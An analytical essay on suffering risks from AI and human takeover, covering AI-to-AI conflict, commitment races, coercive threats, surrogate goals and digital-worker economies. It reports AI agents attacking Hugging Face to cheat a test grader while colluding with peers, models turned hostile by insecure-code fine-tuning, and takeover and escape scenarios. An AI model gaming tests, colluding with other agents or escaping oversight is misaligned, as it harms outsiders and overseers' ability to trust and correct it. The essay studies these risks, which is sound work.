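Davidson's claim that an AI would not be cruel is most convincing if the AI's values are alien, but he doubts they will be. He argues that the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so an AI will probably have goals that people can recognize, and most of these will be good. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, also expects unaligned AIs to share human social and moral concepts.

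If so, the AI is less likely to waste the future, but it might share human ideas about revenge and deserved punishment. Davidson can reply that understanding revenge is different from wanting it, and that developers will reward kindness. This is a good reply if the training works, but the comparison is about AIs that have already escaped their makers' control. Fine-tuning on insecure code has also made models hostile in unrelated conversations, so avoiding rewards for cruelty may not be enough to prevent it.

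These partly human AIs matter more when assessing alignment research. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that extra research matters most when alignment would otherwise narrowly fail, so the right comparison is between a world where people barely solved alignment and one where they barely failed. In the second world, the AI is more likely to keep some human values than other misaligned AIs are. That is encouraging for someone who worries about a wasted future, but it also makes a near miss, and the suffering it could cause, more likely.

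### How far a tyrant's cruelty would reach

Even a sadistic ruler might not care what happens in other galaxies. One commenter imagines that after a human takeover, most of the universe would be pretty good, places close enough to communicate with the dictator would be worse, and the places he saw for himself would be bad. Another disagrees, because many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone everywhere should live. Someone who cared only about power would also have no reason to leave distant resources to other people, and might send self-replicating probes to claim them.

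Distance limits how much suffering a cruel dictator can cause, but it doesn't rule out an s-risk. By Sotala and Gloor's figures, a dictator who tormented the population of a single star would easily cause one. An indifferent AI might control ten million galaxies, or 10¹⁸ stars if each galaxy has a hundred billion. It would cause as much suffering as the dictator if one in 10¹⁸ of the minds it could support existed and suffered equally badly. So if cruelty stays local, the side effects of an indifferent AI's actions could easily cause more suffering.

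Several commenters think people are more likely to recover from a human takeover than from an AI takeover, because a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. One reply is that the ruler would ask an AI how to stay in power, which could bring the immortality that Althaus and Baumann feared. Human rulers might still be easier to influence than an AI, but this advantage would shrink as they used technology to change their bodies and minds.

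How bad a human takeover would be also depends on how people get access to the AI. One commenter worries about companies that refuse to use a dangerous model but fail to protect it from theft. The model would then most likely end up with people able and willing to break into a large company or the US government. With good security, it would be more likely to stay with the company or government meant to control it. The commenter thinks a takeover by thieves would typically be worse than an AI takeover, but doesn't think the same of human takeovers when security is good.

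### Evidence about the motives of AI models

Some experiments support Davidson's claim that language models are kinder than people. Participants in the discussion quote a study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But models differ. In another experiment, groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to help each other, while those based on GPT-4o eventually refused to cooperate. The models also had nothing to gain or lose by being generous.

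Commenters disagree about whether such behaviour counts as kindness. One compares Claude to a covert narcissist who wants to be liked by people but doesn't care about them. Another answers that if a model plays a kind character in every relevant situation, there is no practical difference between the character and the model. But nobody has tested these models in a situation much like ruling the world, so good behaviour in a conversation or a simple game is weak evidence of what a model would do with absolute power.

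More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how an automated program scored the test. They knew the attack was unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

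These motives don't resemble sadism or revenge, which supports Davidson's view that AIs are less likely to hurt people for its own sake. They fit much less well with his description of current models as nice and ethical. The agents cooperated with each other but were willing to harm outsiders to do well on a test. An AI that took over with similar motives might treat other minds' suffering as an acceptable cost of its work, as an indifferent optimizer would.

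The evidence about motives is uncertain because the investigators needed AI to help them analyse the agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the nonprofit research organisation where Wijk is chief scientist, wants future investigations to go further and try to find out whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged its behaviour. The answers would help to test Davidson's expectation that automated training produces AIs devoted to their tasks rather than AIs that want to hurt people.

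## Conflict and threats between powerful AIs

A multipolar future has several powers that could fight each other, whereas a takeover leaves one power with no serious rival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that AIs aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people want different things. The paper defines conflict as any outcome between agents with partly opposed goals that could have been better for one without being worse for another. War fits this definition because both sides would gain from reaching the same result without fighting.

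### Why rational actors fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars keep happening although everyone knows the losses they cause. He sets aside cases where leaders are irrational, or where they enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses. He then asks why two rational states that would suffer the losses themselves don't agree to the outcome the war would have produced.

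Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs them *a* and *b*. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so both prefer a peaceful split if A's share *x* satisfies

**p − a < x < p + b**

If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so such a deal always exists if fighting causes any loss and neither side is risk-seeking. Fearon argues that rational states can fail to reach one for only a few reasons.

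One is private information. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 0.7. If B thinks A's chance is only 50%, it will offer at most 0.6. A could try to correct B's mistake by describing its army, but a weak state would make the same claims to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe A.

Another cause of war is the inability to commit. Suppose the territory that A and B are disputing yields 1 a year for ten years, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% after the first year. A could then demand the whole territory, since B would expect to gain nothing from fighting. If B fights now, its 40% chance of winning is worth about four years of the territory's yield, but A can hand over at most one year's yield before the balance shifts. A could promise to keep its later demands moderate, but nothing would make it keep that promise, so B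 attacks before its chances fall. Fearon explains preventive wars this way, and argues that a shift in power wouldn't cause them if the rising state could commit to keeping its promises.

Two sides may also fight because the thing they want cannot be divided, such as the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the loser can receive something else in exchange, or they can take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the throne would offer the same odds as the war without the destruction.

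### What AIs could settle that states cannot

Unlike states, AIs might be able to let a rival read their code or build a successor that has to follow published instructions. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argue that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which could do most of what people can) will end up in a conflict that is bad by human standards only if at least one of two things is true. Either the conflict isn't costly for the AIs themselves, meaning that no available outcome is better for all of them, or the AIs are capable of waging a costly conflict but not capable enough to avoid it.

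Inspection would be the most effective way to remove private information. An AI that could read its rival's code and count its weapons wouldn't need to trust the rival's claims. But the rival might show code that it doesn't actually run, and full inspection could reveal a weakness that an enemy could use to win. The AIs would want a way to verify one fact, such as the size of a fleet, without exposing the rest.

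Binding promises would deal with shifts in power. A rising AI could build a successor that is unable to demand more than the agreed share, so the other AI would no longer have to attack early. Promises can also be conditional. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives the example of an AI that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if its opponent has committed to the same strategy. Indivisible stakes would be the easiest to handle, since both AIs could bind themselves to accept the result of a lottery.

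This requires tools for transparency and commitment between AIs that nobody has built, and Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results in this area as still very much theoretical. Even with perfect tools, conflict could still arise, because an AI that wants its rival to suffer may not see the conflict as a loss, and an AI that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats.

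### How a threat becomes suffering

Wars between AIs could cause suffering as a side effect, for instance if the machines that fight can feel pain or if each side runs detailed simulations of the other. Threats are more worrying because the harm is intended. A threat works only if it targets something the other side cares about. An enemy of a paperclip maximizer would threaten to destroy its paperclips rather than to torture someone, because the maximizer wouldn't care about the torture.

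If all powerful AIs were indifferent to suffering, they would have no reason to use it as a weapon against each other. Threatening to cause suffering becomes useful once one power cares about it, whether that power is a human government or an AI that has learned human values. The most dangerous case may be an indifferent threatener and a target that cares, since a threatener with ordinary empathy would hesitate to carry out the threat. The danger would be greater if the threatener could create digital minds to use as hostages.

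Suppose a threatener demands resources worth 10. If the target refuses, the threatener pays 1 to torment minds that the target cares about, which the target counts as a loss of 100. If the target yields with probability *q*, the threatener expects

**10q − 1 × (1 − q) = 11q − 1**

The threat is worth making if *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. This assumes that the threatener loses nothing by making the threat and really will carry it out. The numbers and units are invented to illustrate how the suffering depends on the target's resolve.

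| Chance that the target yields | Threatener's expected gain | Does it threaten? | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | Yes | 90 |
| 20% | 1.2 | Yes | 80 |
| 50% | 4.5 | Yes | 50 |
| 90% | 8.9 | Yes | 10 |

A target that almost never yields is safe, while one that almost always yields loses its resources but little suffering results. The worst position is just above the threshold, where threats are barely worth making and the threatener has to carry out nine in ten of them. A tendency to refuse protects the target only if the threatener knows about it. If the target yields 5% of the time but the threatener believes it yields 20% of the time, the threatener will make the threat, and the torment will follow with 95% probability.

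When a threatener loses less by carrying out a threat, making it can be worthwhile even if the target is less likely to yield. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could make coercion easier and more widespread if it improves cyberattacks faster than defences. If the threatener lost 0.1 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, threatening would be worthwhile whenever the target had more than about a 1% chance of yielding.

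*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describes a threat made from inside a simulation. In 2050, people live in a utopia with an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) and use it to simulate how history might have gone differently. In half of the simulations, a paperclip maximizer takes over. The simulated maximizer expects someone to be watching, and it announces that it, or something like it elsewhere in the universe, will one day simulate its watchers and torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. The people check its code, find that the threat is sincere, and start making paperclips. The maximizer has no interest in torture itself and threatens it only because its watchers want to avoid it.

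This depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that a distant AI could simulate its watchers accurately and that people would give in to a threat from something they could switch off. A threat between two neighbours that can attack each other does not depend on any of these assumptions.

### When both sides commit in advance

If the target refuses, a threatener that hasn't committed itself gains nothing by carrying out its threat and lowers its own payoff by 1. It would do better to give up, so a target that knows this can safely refuse. The threatener therefore wants to commit to its threat before the target answers. The target wants to commit to refusing before the threatener does anything, because there is no point in threatening someone who can't give in.

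*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. The outcomes below use the numbers from the threat above and list the threatener's result first.

| | Target has not committed | Target has committed to refuse |
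|---|---|---|
| **Threatener has not committed** | Whoever commits next wins | No threat: 0 and 0 |
| **Threatener has committed** | Target yields: +10 and −10 | Torment: −1 and −100 |

Suppose that neither side can see yet whether the other has committed, and that if neither has, each is equally likely to commit next. Waiting then gives the threatener 5 and the target −5 on average in the top-left case. Let *t* be the chance that the threatener has already committed. The target loses 100*t* on average if it commits now and 10*t* + 5(1 − *t*) if it waits, so it should commit if *t* is below 1/19, or about 5%. By a similar calculation, the threatener should commit if it thinks the chance that the target has committed is below 5/6.

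Both sides could reasonably hold such beliefs and then discover that they have both made commitments they can't undo. In one equilibrium of this game, each side commits with exactly the probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and waiting. The disaster then happens with probability 1/19 × 5/6, or about 4.4%, even though neither side has made a mistake.

An AI can end up in this position without intending to threaten anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

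Bargaining solutions can differ considerably in how they divide the same resources. Suppose A always wants more of a galaxy, while B has no use for more than half. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A irrevocably commits to demanding two thirds and B to demanding half, because each considers its own demand fair, their claims exceed the galaxy by a sixth. Each then thinks the other is bullying it, and neither can back down.

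DiGiovanni gives a simpler example, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check the other's commitment. They could avoid this conflict by each adding an exception that drops the demand if the other's is incompatible. But each AI has a reason to leave the exception out, because a rival that knew about it would deliberately make a high demand.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way to limit the damage instead. Each AI decides what share of a pie to demand without looking at the other's decision, and then punishes excessive demands in proportion. If both demand 51%, each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each AI's final share *x* is therefore given by *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so each gets 47%. The demands add up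 to 2 points more than the whole pie, and the AIs destroy 6% of it.

The scheme works well when the two claims add up to only slightly more than 100%. The loss is three times the overlap, until nothing is left. In DiGiovanni's example, where each AI claims 60%, the rule leaves each with 20% and destroys the other 60%. The post also identifies what might be a fatal flaw. An AI could do better by yielding to rivals that committed before they knew it would make this exception, since yielding to them wouldn't encourage anyone to make such commitments. If AIs reason like that, stubborn early commitments become advantageous again.

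### Spite

Fearon remarks that war is wasteful "unless states enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". Spite is a preference for someone else's loss, and a spiteful AI comes close to being this exception. Suppose each side counts every unit the other loses as a gain of *s* units. The range of peaceful deals then shrinks from *a* + *b* to

**(a + b) × (1 − s) / (1 + s)**

If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range of possible deals is 0.2 wide without spite and about 0.07 wide if *s* is ½. No deals are left if *s* is 1, meaning each side cares as much about hurting the other as about helping itself. So it takes a great deal of spite to make ordinary wars unavoidable, but much less to change how threats work. If the threatener loses 1 by tormenting the target's hostages and the target loses 100, the threatener comes out ahead when *s* is above 0.01. It wouldn't need to commit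 in advance, because it would want to carry out the threat anyway. The two sides could still make a deal, since the target would give up far more to stop the torment than the threatener gains from it, but the threatener could demand concessions again and again.

Competition can favour spiteful behaviour even if nobody wants it. Suppose developers train several AIs against each other and keep the ones that score highest relative to the average of the others. If one AI can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, doing so among *n* AIs changes its relative score by −1 + 3/(*n* − 1). With two AIs it gains 2, with four it breaks even, and with eleven it loses 0.7. Spite is therefore most advantageous when a few large rivals compete, which is how many people imagine a race to build advanced AI.

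A general AI system that learned to hurt rivals in a training game might carry the habit into other situations, much as language models trained on insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. A narrower system might learn only the game. Chess programs, for example, try to make their opponents lose, but nobody thinks they would do so outside chess. AIs could also learn vengefulness from human writing, which contains a great deal of revenge. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing the data and the training to reduce vengefulness and the tendency to see every interaction as zero-sum.

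An AI without spite might still commit itself to revenge because revenge deters attackers. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommends that a civilisation bind itself never to yield to threats and to do half as much harm in return to anyone who attacks it. This policy would work well if everybody knew about it. But if a misunderstanding triggered the retaliation, the victims would suffer just as much as from a spiteful attack.

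### Language models in conflict games

Experiments on conflict between language models have mostly used simple games or imaginary crises. Hammond and colleagues report that Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations and tested five language models. All five escalated in some form, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options, and arms races developed quickly. Hammond and colleagues also cite studies which found that language models often respond more aggressively than people do in military simulations.

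Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested cooperation over shared resources with a benchmark called GovSim. Groups of agents fished in the same lake, grazed animals on the same pasture or managed industrial pollution. Each agent could take more for itself at the expense of the group's future supply. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced ones kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In earlier work on such dilemmas, one agent's greed often led the others to take more too.

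These results are weak evidence about advanced AI. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much less capable than current ones. They also had nothing of their own at stake, and a model trained on many stories about wars may escalate because the wars in those stories usually do. The results still count against the idea that training a model to be helpful and polite is enough to make it good at avoiding conflict with other AIs. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated with each other too readily.

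DiGiovanni wants tests that target commitments more directly. He plans to look for cases where a model clearly errs, for example by recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. He also finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about how to make conflict less harmful, even when given a lot of background material.

### Giving the threatener a harmless target

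If threats can't be prevented, it may still be possible to redirect them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore instructs his agent to care just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

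The agent's aversion to burnt money is a *surrogate goal*, a goal that someone gives an AI so that threats target it instead of what that person really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it a year later. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea with his decoy, the meaningless string on a piece of paper.

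In the earlier example of a threat, suppose the target yields 20% of the time. The threatener expects to gain 1.2, and the target expects to lose 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82. If the target has a surrogate goal, the threatener responds to a refusal by doing something harmless, and loses 1 by doing so. The threatener still expects to gain 1.2, but the target expects to lose only 0.2 × 10 = 2. The expected suffering falls from 80 to zero.

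As described so far, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The target can provide one by choosing a surrogate threat that the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out. If the threatener loses 0.9 by burning something, instead of the 1 it would lose by carrying out the original threat, it expects 1.28 from the surrogate threat and 1.2 from the original one. Or the target can become slightly less willing to yield to original threats. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this could backfire if the threatener hasn't heard about the surrogate goal, because the target would then refuse real threats more often.

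A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI. This is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. If **p** is the list of strategies, *f* is the change and *uᵢ* is the payoff to agent *i*, then for every agent and every **p** under consideration,

**uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)**

SPIs don't require agents to agree on what is fair, so they could help two AIs with incompatible ideas of bullying. DiGiovanni's other examples don't change the agents' goals. Two AIs could agree that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. They could also agree to a more modest SPI, under which they would still fight but do less damage. For example, one AI might demand a 50% say in the values of a successor, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday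 device if it doesn't get it. Both could keep their demands but commit to fighting without the device.

The simulated war could itself add to s-risk, because the simulated soldiers and civilians might suffer unless both AIs were willing to trust a less detailed simulation.

### Training an agent to respond to harmless threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each containing a normal threat and a threat to burn an equal amount of money. The model had to decide whether to give in, and a method counted as successful if it made the model respond to the two threats in the same way. They compared four methods:

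- explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt
- fine-tuning the model to give the same answers to both kinds of threat
- a three-step procedure that detects the threat to burn money, translates it into a normal threat and asks for a response
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the model that makes the final decision receives only a normal threat. If the prompt also included the fact that nobody would get hurt, the model might be less likely to give in, which would stop the arrangement from working.

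Fine-tuning and one of the three-step procedures worked about equally well, and both were far better than a simple prompt. Tests for side effects covered pointless threats, ordinary situations in which the agent could stop money from being burnt, and standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The three-step approach did best on these tests because it intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and prompting had strong undesirable side effects in some of them.

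The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2026. They also tested only the target's side of the arrangement, so they don't show that a real threatener would believe the surrogate goal is real or switch to threatening it.

### Where surrogate goals fail

Convincing a threatener that a surrogate goal is real is a serious difficulty, since anyone would like a rival to waste its threats on something harmless. Suppose the threatener suspects that the goal is fake and that the target would never yield to a surrogate threat. The target can compensate by choosing a surrogate that the threatener can target without any loss to itself. The threatener then gains 2 from a surrogate threat if the goal is real and nothing if it is fake, so it still prefers the original threat, which gives it 1.2, if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the goal is fake.

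Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, raises the related problem that each side may have private information about how attractive the different threats are. If carrying out the harmless action turned out to lower the threatener's payoff by 3, a surrogate threat would lose it 0.4 on average, so it would go back to threatening torment.

The target also has to keep giving in to threats. Once the threats are harmless, it will have an incentive to refuse more often. If it gives in only 5% of the time, the threatener no longer gains by making surrogate threats. DiGiovanni therefore investigates how an AI could prove that the safer arrangement hasn't made it bargain harder. He considers it arguable that surrogate goals work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because an AI that isn't yet exposed to the threats might set its demands too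 high.

Surrogate goals don't work against a spiteful threatener, because it wants the real harm. If *s* is 0.02, the threatener gains 1 from tormenting the hostages and loses 1 from the harmless action. No version of the harmless action is as good for the threatener as the torment unless the target compensates it for the difference.

With other kinds of SPI, two AIs may have several to choose from and might insist on different ones, which brings back the bargaining problem that SPIs were supposed to solve. DiGiovanni cites a 2024 result in which each agent has a reason to agree and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely, but the proof relies on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify. Finding an SPI can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that for some kinds of agreement, even deciding whether one exists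 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which sounds like a sensible protection against misalignment. Under this rule, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to ask a human. But this exception would need very careful wording, because it would let an AI change its goals once all humans are dead.

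### Would advanced AIs avoid all this?

There is a good case that powerful AIs would nearly always avoid destructive conflict. Such conflict leaves every side worse off than some possible compromise would, and more intelligent agents should be better at finding that compromise. AIs might search through more options than human diplomats can, monitor agreements and act as mediators. *What Would Power Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do* argues, with examples from nature, that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. DiGiovanni also expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default.

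Similar AIs may have a further reason for restraint. If two copies of the same model face each other, each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it attacks, it will probably be attacked too. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a possible basis for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It would help less with threats, because the AI making a threat and the AI receiving it face different choices, and it would not help between AIs that reason in unrelated ways.

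*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also denies that AIs would have to commit in a hurry. It argues that an AI can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at what the other side has committed to. No intelligent agent could gain by making itself stubborn, because its rivals would refuse to look at its commitments until they had made their own. The author was 75% confident that this would work, but became less confident after finding a flaw in the argument. An AI might find it hard to think about a rival at all without predicting what it would do.

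Kokotajlo's main reply is that an AI may lock itself into a commitment before it is wise enough to see the danger. Each AI gains by committing before the other does, so the pressure to commit is greatest while it still knows little. Being good at science or engineering doesn't guarantee good judgment about commitments, and the people who build an AI could make the mistake on its behalf. Kokotajlo accepts that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, but expects some of the reasons for this to disappear. People find it hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code. Some AIs may also be so well protected that nobody can retaliate against them, and an AI that faces one decisive confrontation has little use for a good reputation.

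Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and the optimists can accept that conflict is possible. They disagree about how rare it would be. Even if AIs settled 999 out of 1,000 disputes peacefully, the one exception could cause almost all of the suffering from conflict.

The risk also affects how much good it does to align one AI while others remain indifferent. Kokotajlo warns that if an AI with human values fought many other powers, people might wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead. But an AI that cares about suffering can also prevent a great deal of it, and other powers would threaten it only if they expected to gain by doing so. In the example above, they would stop if they knew it would refuse with a probability above 10/11.

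## Competition without open conflict

Actors that never fight or threaten each other can still compete for customers, territory and influence. If it costs more to run digital workers without making them suffer, an actor who pays the extra cost has less to spend on growth. Over time, actors who don't pay it will own a growing share of all digital workers. This can happen even if every actor would prefer a world without the suffering.

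Suppose two companies start out equally large, but one protects its digital workers and as a result shrinks by 1% a year relative to its rival. After 100 years it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as large as the rival, and its share of their combined workforce has fallen from half to 27%. After 500 years it is less than 1% as large.

However, a cost of 1% usually slows growth by much less than one percentage point. If both companies reinvest 20% of their output and grow by 5% a year, and protection costs 1% of output, the careful company can pay for it out of its owners' consumption and grow just as fast. If it cuts investment instead, it grows by 4.75% a year and is still 79% as large as its rival after a century.

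Careful actors may also be more patient. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note that altruists have a reason to save more, because their savings can help more people later. If the careful company's owners gave up consumption worth 2% of output, they could pay for protection and still outgrow the rival. But Moorhouse and MacAskill add that selfish or misguided people can be patient too, and that patient actors may not have time to pull ahead if the most important decisions come early.

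Price competition is harsher. If all companies have to sell at cost, their owners have no profits to give up, and a company whose costs are 1% higher may lose all its customers. People willing to sacrifice 2% of their wealth to prevent suffering can do so only if they have wealth to spare.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence first risks a race to the bottom on safety. Protections for digital workers would probably be easier to abandon than safety, because developers may gain nothing from them, while an AI that developers can't control could kill them.

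### An economy of copied workers

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, the economist Robin Hanson explains that factories could produce *ems*, his name for whole-brain emulations, as fast as anyone wanted. Their population would then grow rapidly, he says, and competition would push wages down to near subsistence. He points out that most humans in history, and most animals, have lived near that level.

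Wages would fall because anyone could profit by making another worker. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $10 an hour for its work, investors will keep making copies until pay falls to about $1 an hour. A human who needs $5 an hour to live on can't compete.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading guide to the book, he assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid change, little regulation and strong property rights. Human wages would then fall to around the price of the substitutes, which may be too little to live on, though people who owned property could still be rich. According to an economist's account on Econlib, Hanson thinks the "tiny fraction" of our descendants who aren't robots might well keep a high standard of living, while most of the robots live near subsistence.

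An em living at subsistence earns just enough to pay for its computing time. It doesn't go hungry, but it has nothing left for a holiday or anything else that doesn't make it more productive. Hanson has long argued that such lives can be worth living, since poor people have generally found theirs to be, and that a huge population of ems could therefore be a good thing.

Bostrom is more doubtful. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, he warns against judging ems' mood by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. He considers the average mood of today's human workers only moderately more relevant. His main reason is that an em's owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood made it most productive. He sees no compelling reason to expect that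 mood to be pleasant. He also worries that competition could eventually replace conscious workers with unconscious ones, leaving a rich economy with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

Hanson's evidence comes from people whose moods no employer could set, so it is a poor guide to workers designed for profit. Copying would also make small differences in productivity very important. Investors would copy an anxious em a billion times if it did 1% more work than a contented one, but if the contented em did more, competition would spread contentment without making anyone worse off. Nobody knows which is more productive, and this could differ between jobs.

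Even if Hanson is right about the average em, there could be an s-risk. If 99% of ten trillion ems enjoy their lives, 100 billion don't, which is more than ten times the number of people alive today. Hanson could still consider this a good world, since an s-risk needn't be bad on balance.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, expects most ems to be copies that rich ems make of themselves just to have fun. Another participant wouldn't want happy copies unless they could share their memories with him. Competition also discourages making such copies, because an em that spends its money on them will grow more slowly than one that spends it on workers.

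### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70% of GDP.

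States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a government can tax AI profits and use machines to keep order. It then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend on them less.

Competition pushes companies to give up human oversight, because a company that insists on it will lose to one that lets AI make faster and better decisions. States face similar pressure from rival states. People also cannot easily use one institution to protect them from another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support the unemployed, it gains economic power over the people it supports.

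David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He sees aligned AI as the biggest reason for hope, since it could warn people about what was happening and help them respond. But people can fail to coordinate even when they all see a disaster coming, as before a world war. Governments might also keep the most obedient AI for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help organize a protest.

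Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could lead to human extinction, but they also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich while losing their say in how the world develops. They don't argue that digital minds would suffer. Even if all eight billion people became miserable, their misery would have to last a very long time to far exceed all past suffering on Earth.

Disempowerment can lead to an s-risk through the loss of people willing to pay for better treatment. If people control only 1% of the economy and will give up 2% of their wealth to prevent suffering, they can spend 0.02% of the whole economy on it. If painless workers cost 1% more, that is enough to spare one worker in fifty.

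Being needed, the subject of Duvenaud's remark, mainly helps those who can refuse to cooperate. It would not necessarily protect digital workers, even though the economy would depend on them completely. Plantations needed slaves and farms need chickens, but being needed did not protect the slaves and does not protect the chickens. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many groups won better treatment through protests and strikes, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could organize.

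The loss of human influence would also remove some sources of suffering, such as the human desire for retribution. Duvenaud imagines a society that comes to see humans as a waste of resources, because the same resources could simulate perhaps millions of "much more sympathetic" beings. Such a society would be terrible for humans, but it might not increase suffering if those beings were happy.

### Paying others to prevent suffering

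When several powers coexist, a group that cares about digital minds can protect those in its own territory even if everyone else ignores them. It can also pay others to treat their workers better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering may do better by trading with people who have other values than by fighting them for total control.

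For example, suppose a group that cares about digital workers owns 5% of all resources, and painless workers cost 1% more. The group could cover the extra cost for everyone else with 0.95% of all resources, or about a fifth of its own, and every worker would be spared pain. If it instead fought for control of everything and had a 5% chance of winning, there would be a 95% chance that no workers were spared. The trade is possible as long as painless workers cost at most about 5.3% more, since covering that difference would take everything the group owned.

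Moorhouse and MacAskill call this *moral trade*, and give better treatment of digital beings as an example of what a minority could get through it. They expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by finding and negotiating them and enforcing the contracts. Trade works best when the parties want different things, for example if one group wants to build its utopia in the Milky Way and another would be just as happy with distant galaxies. It works badly when each group wants as many resources as possible for its own very specific purpose.

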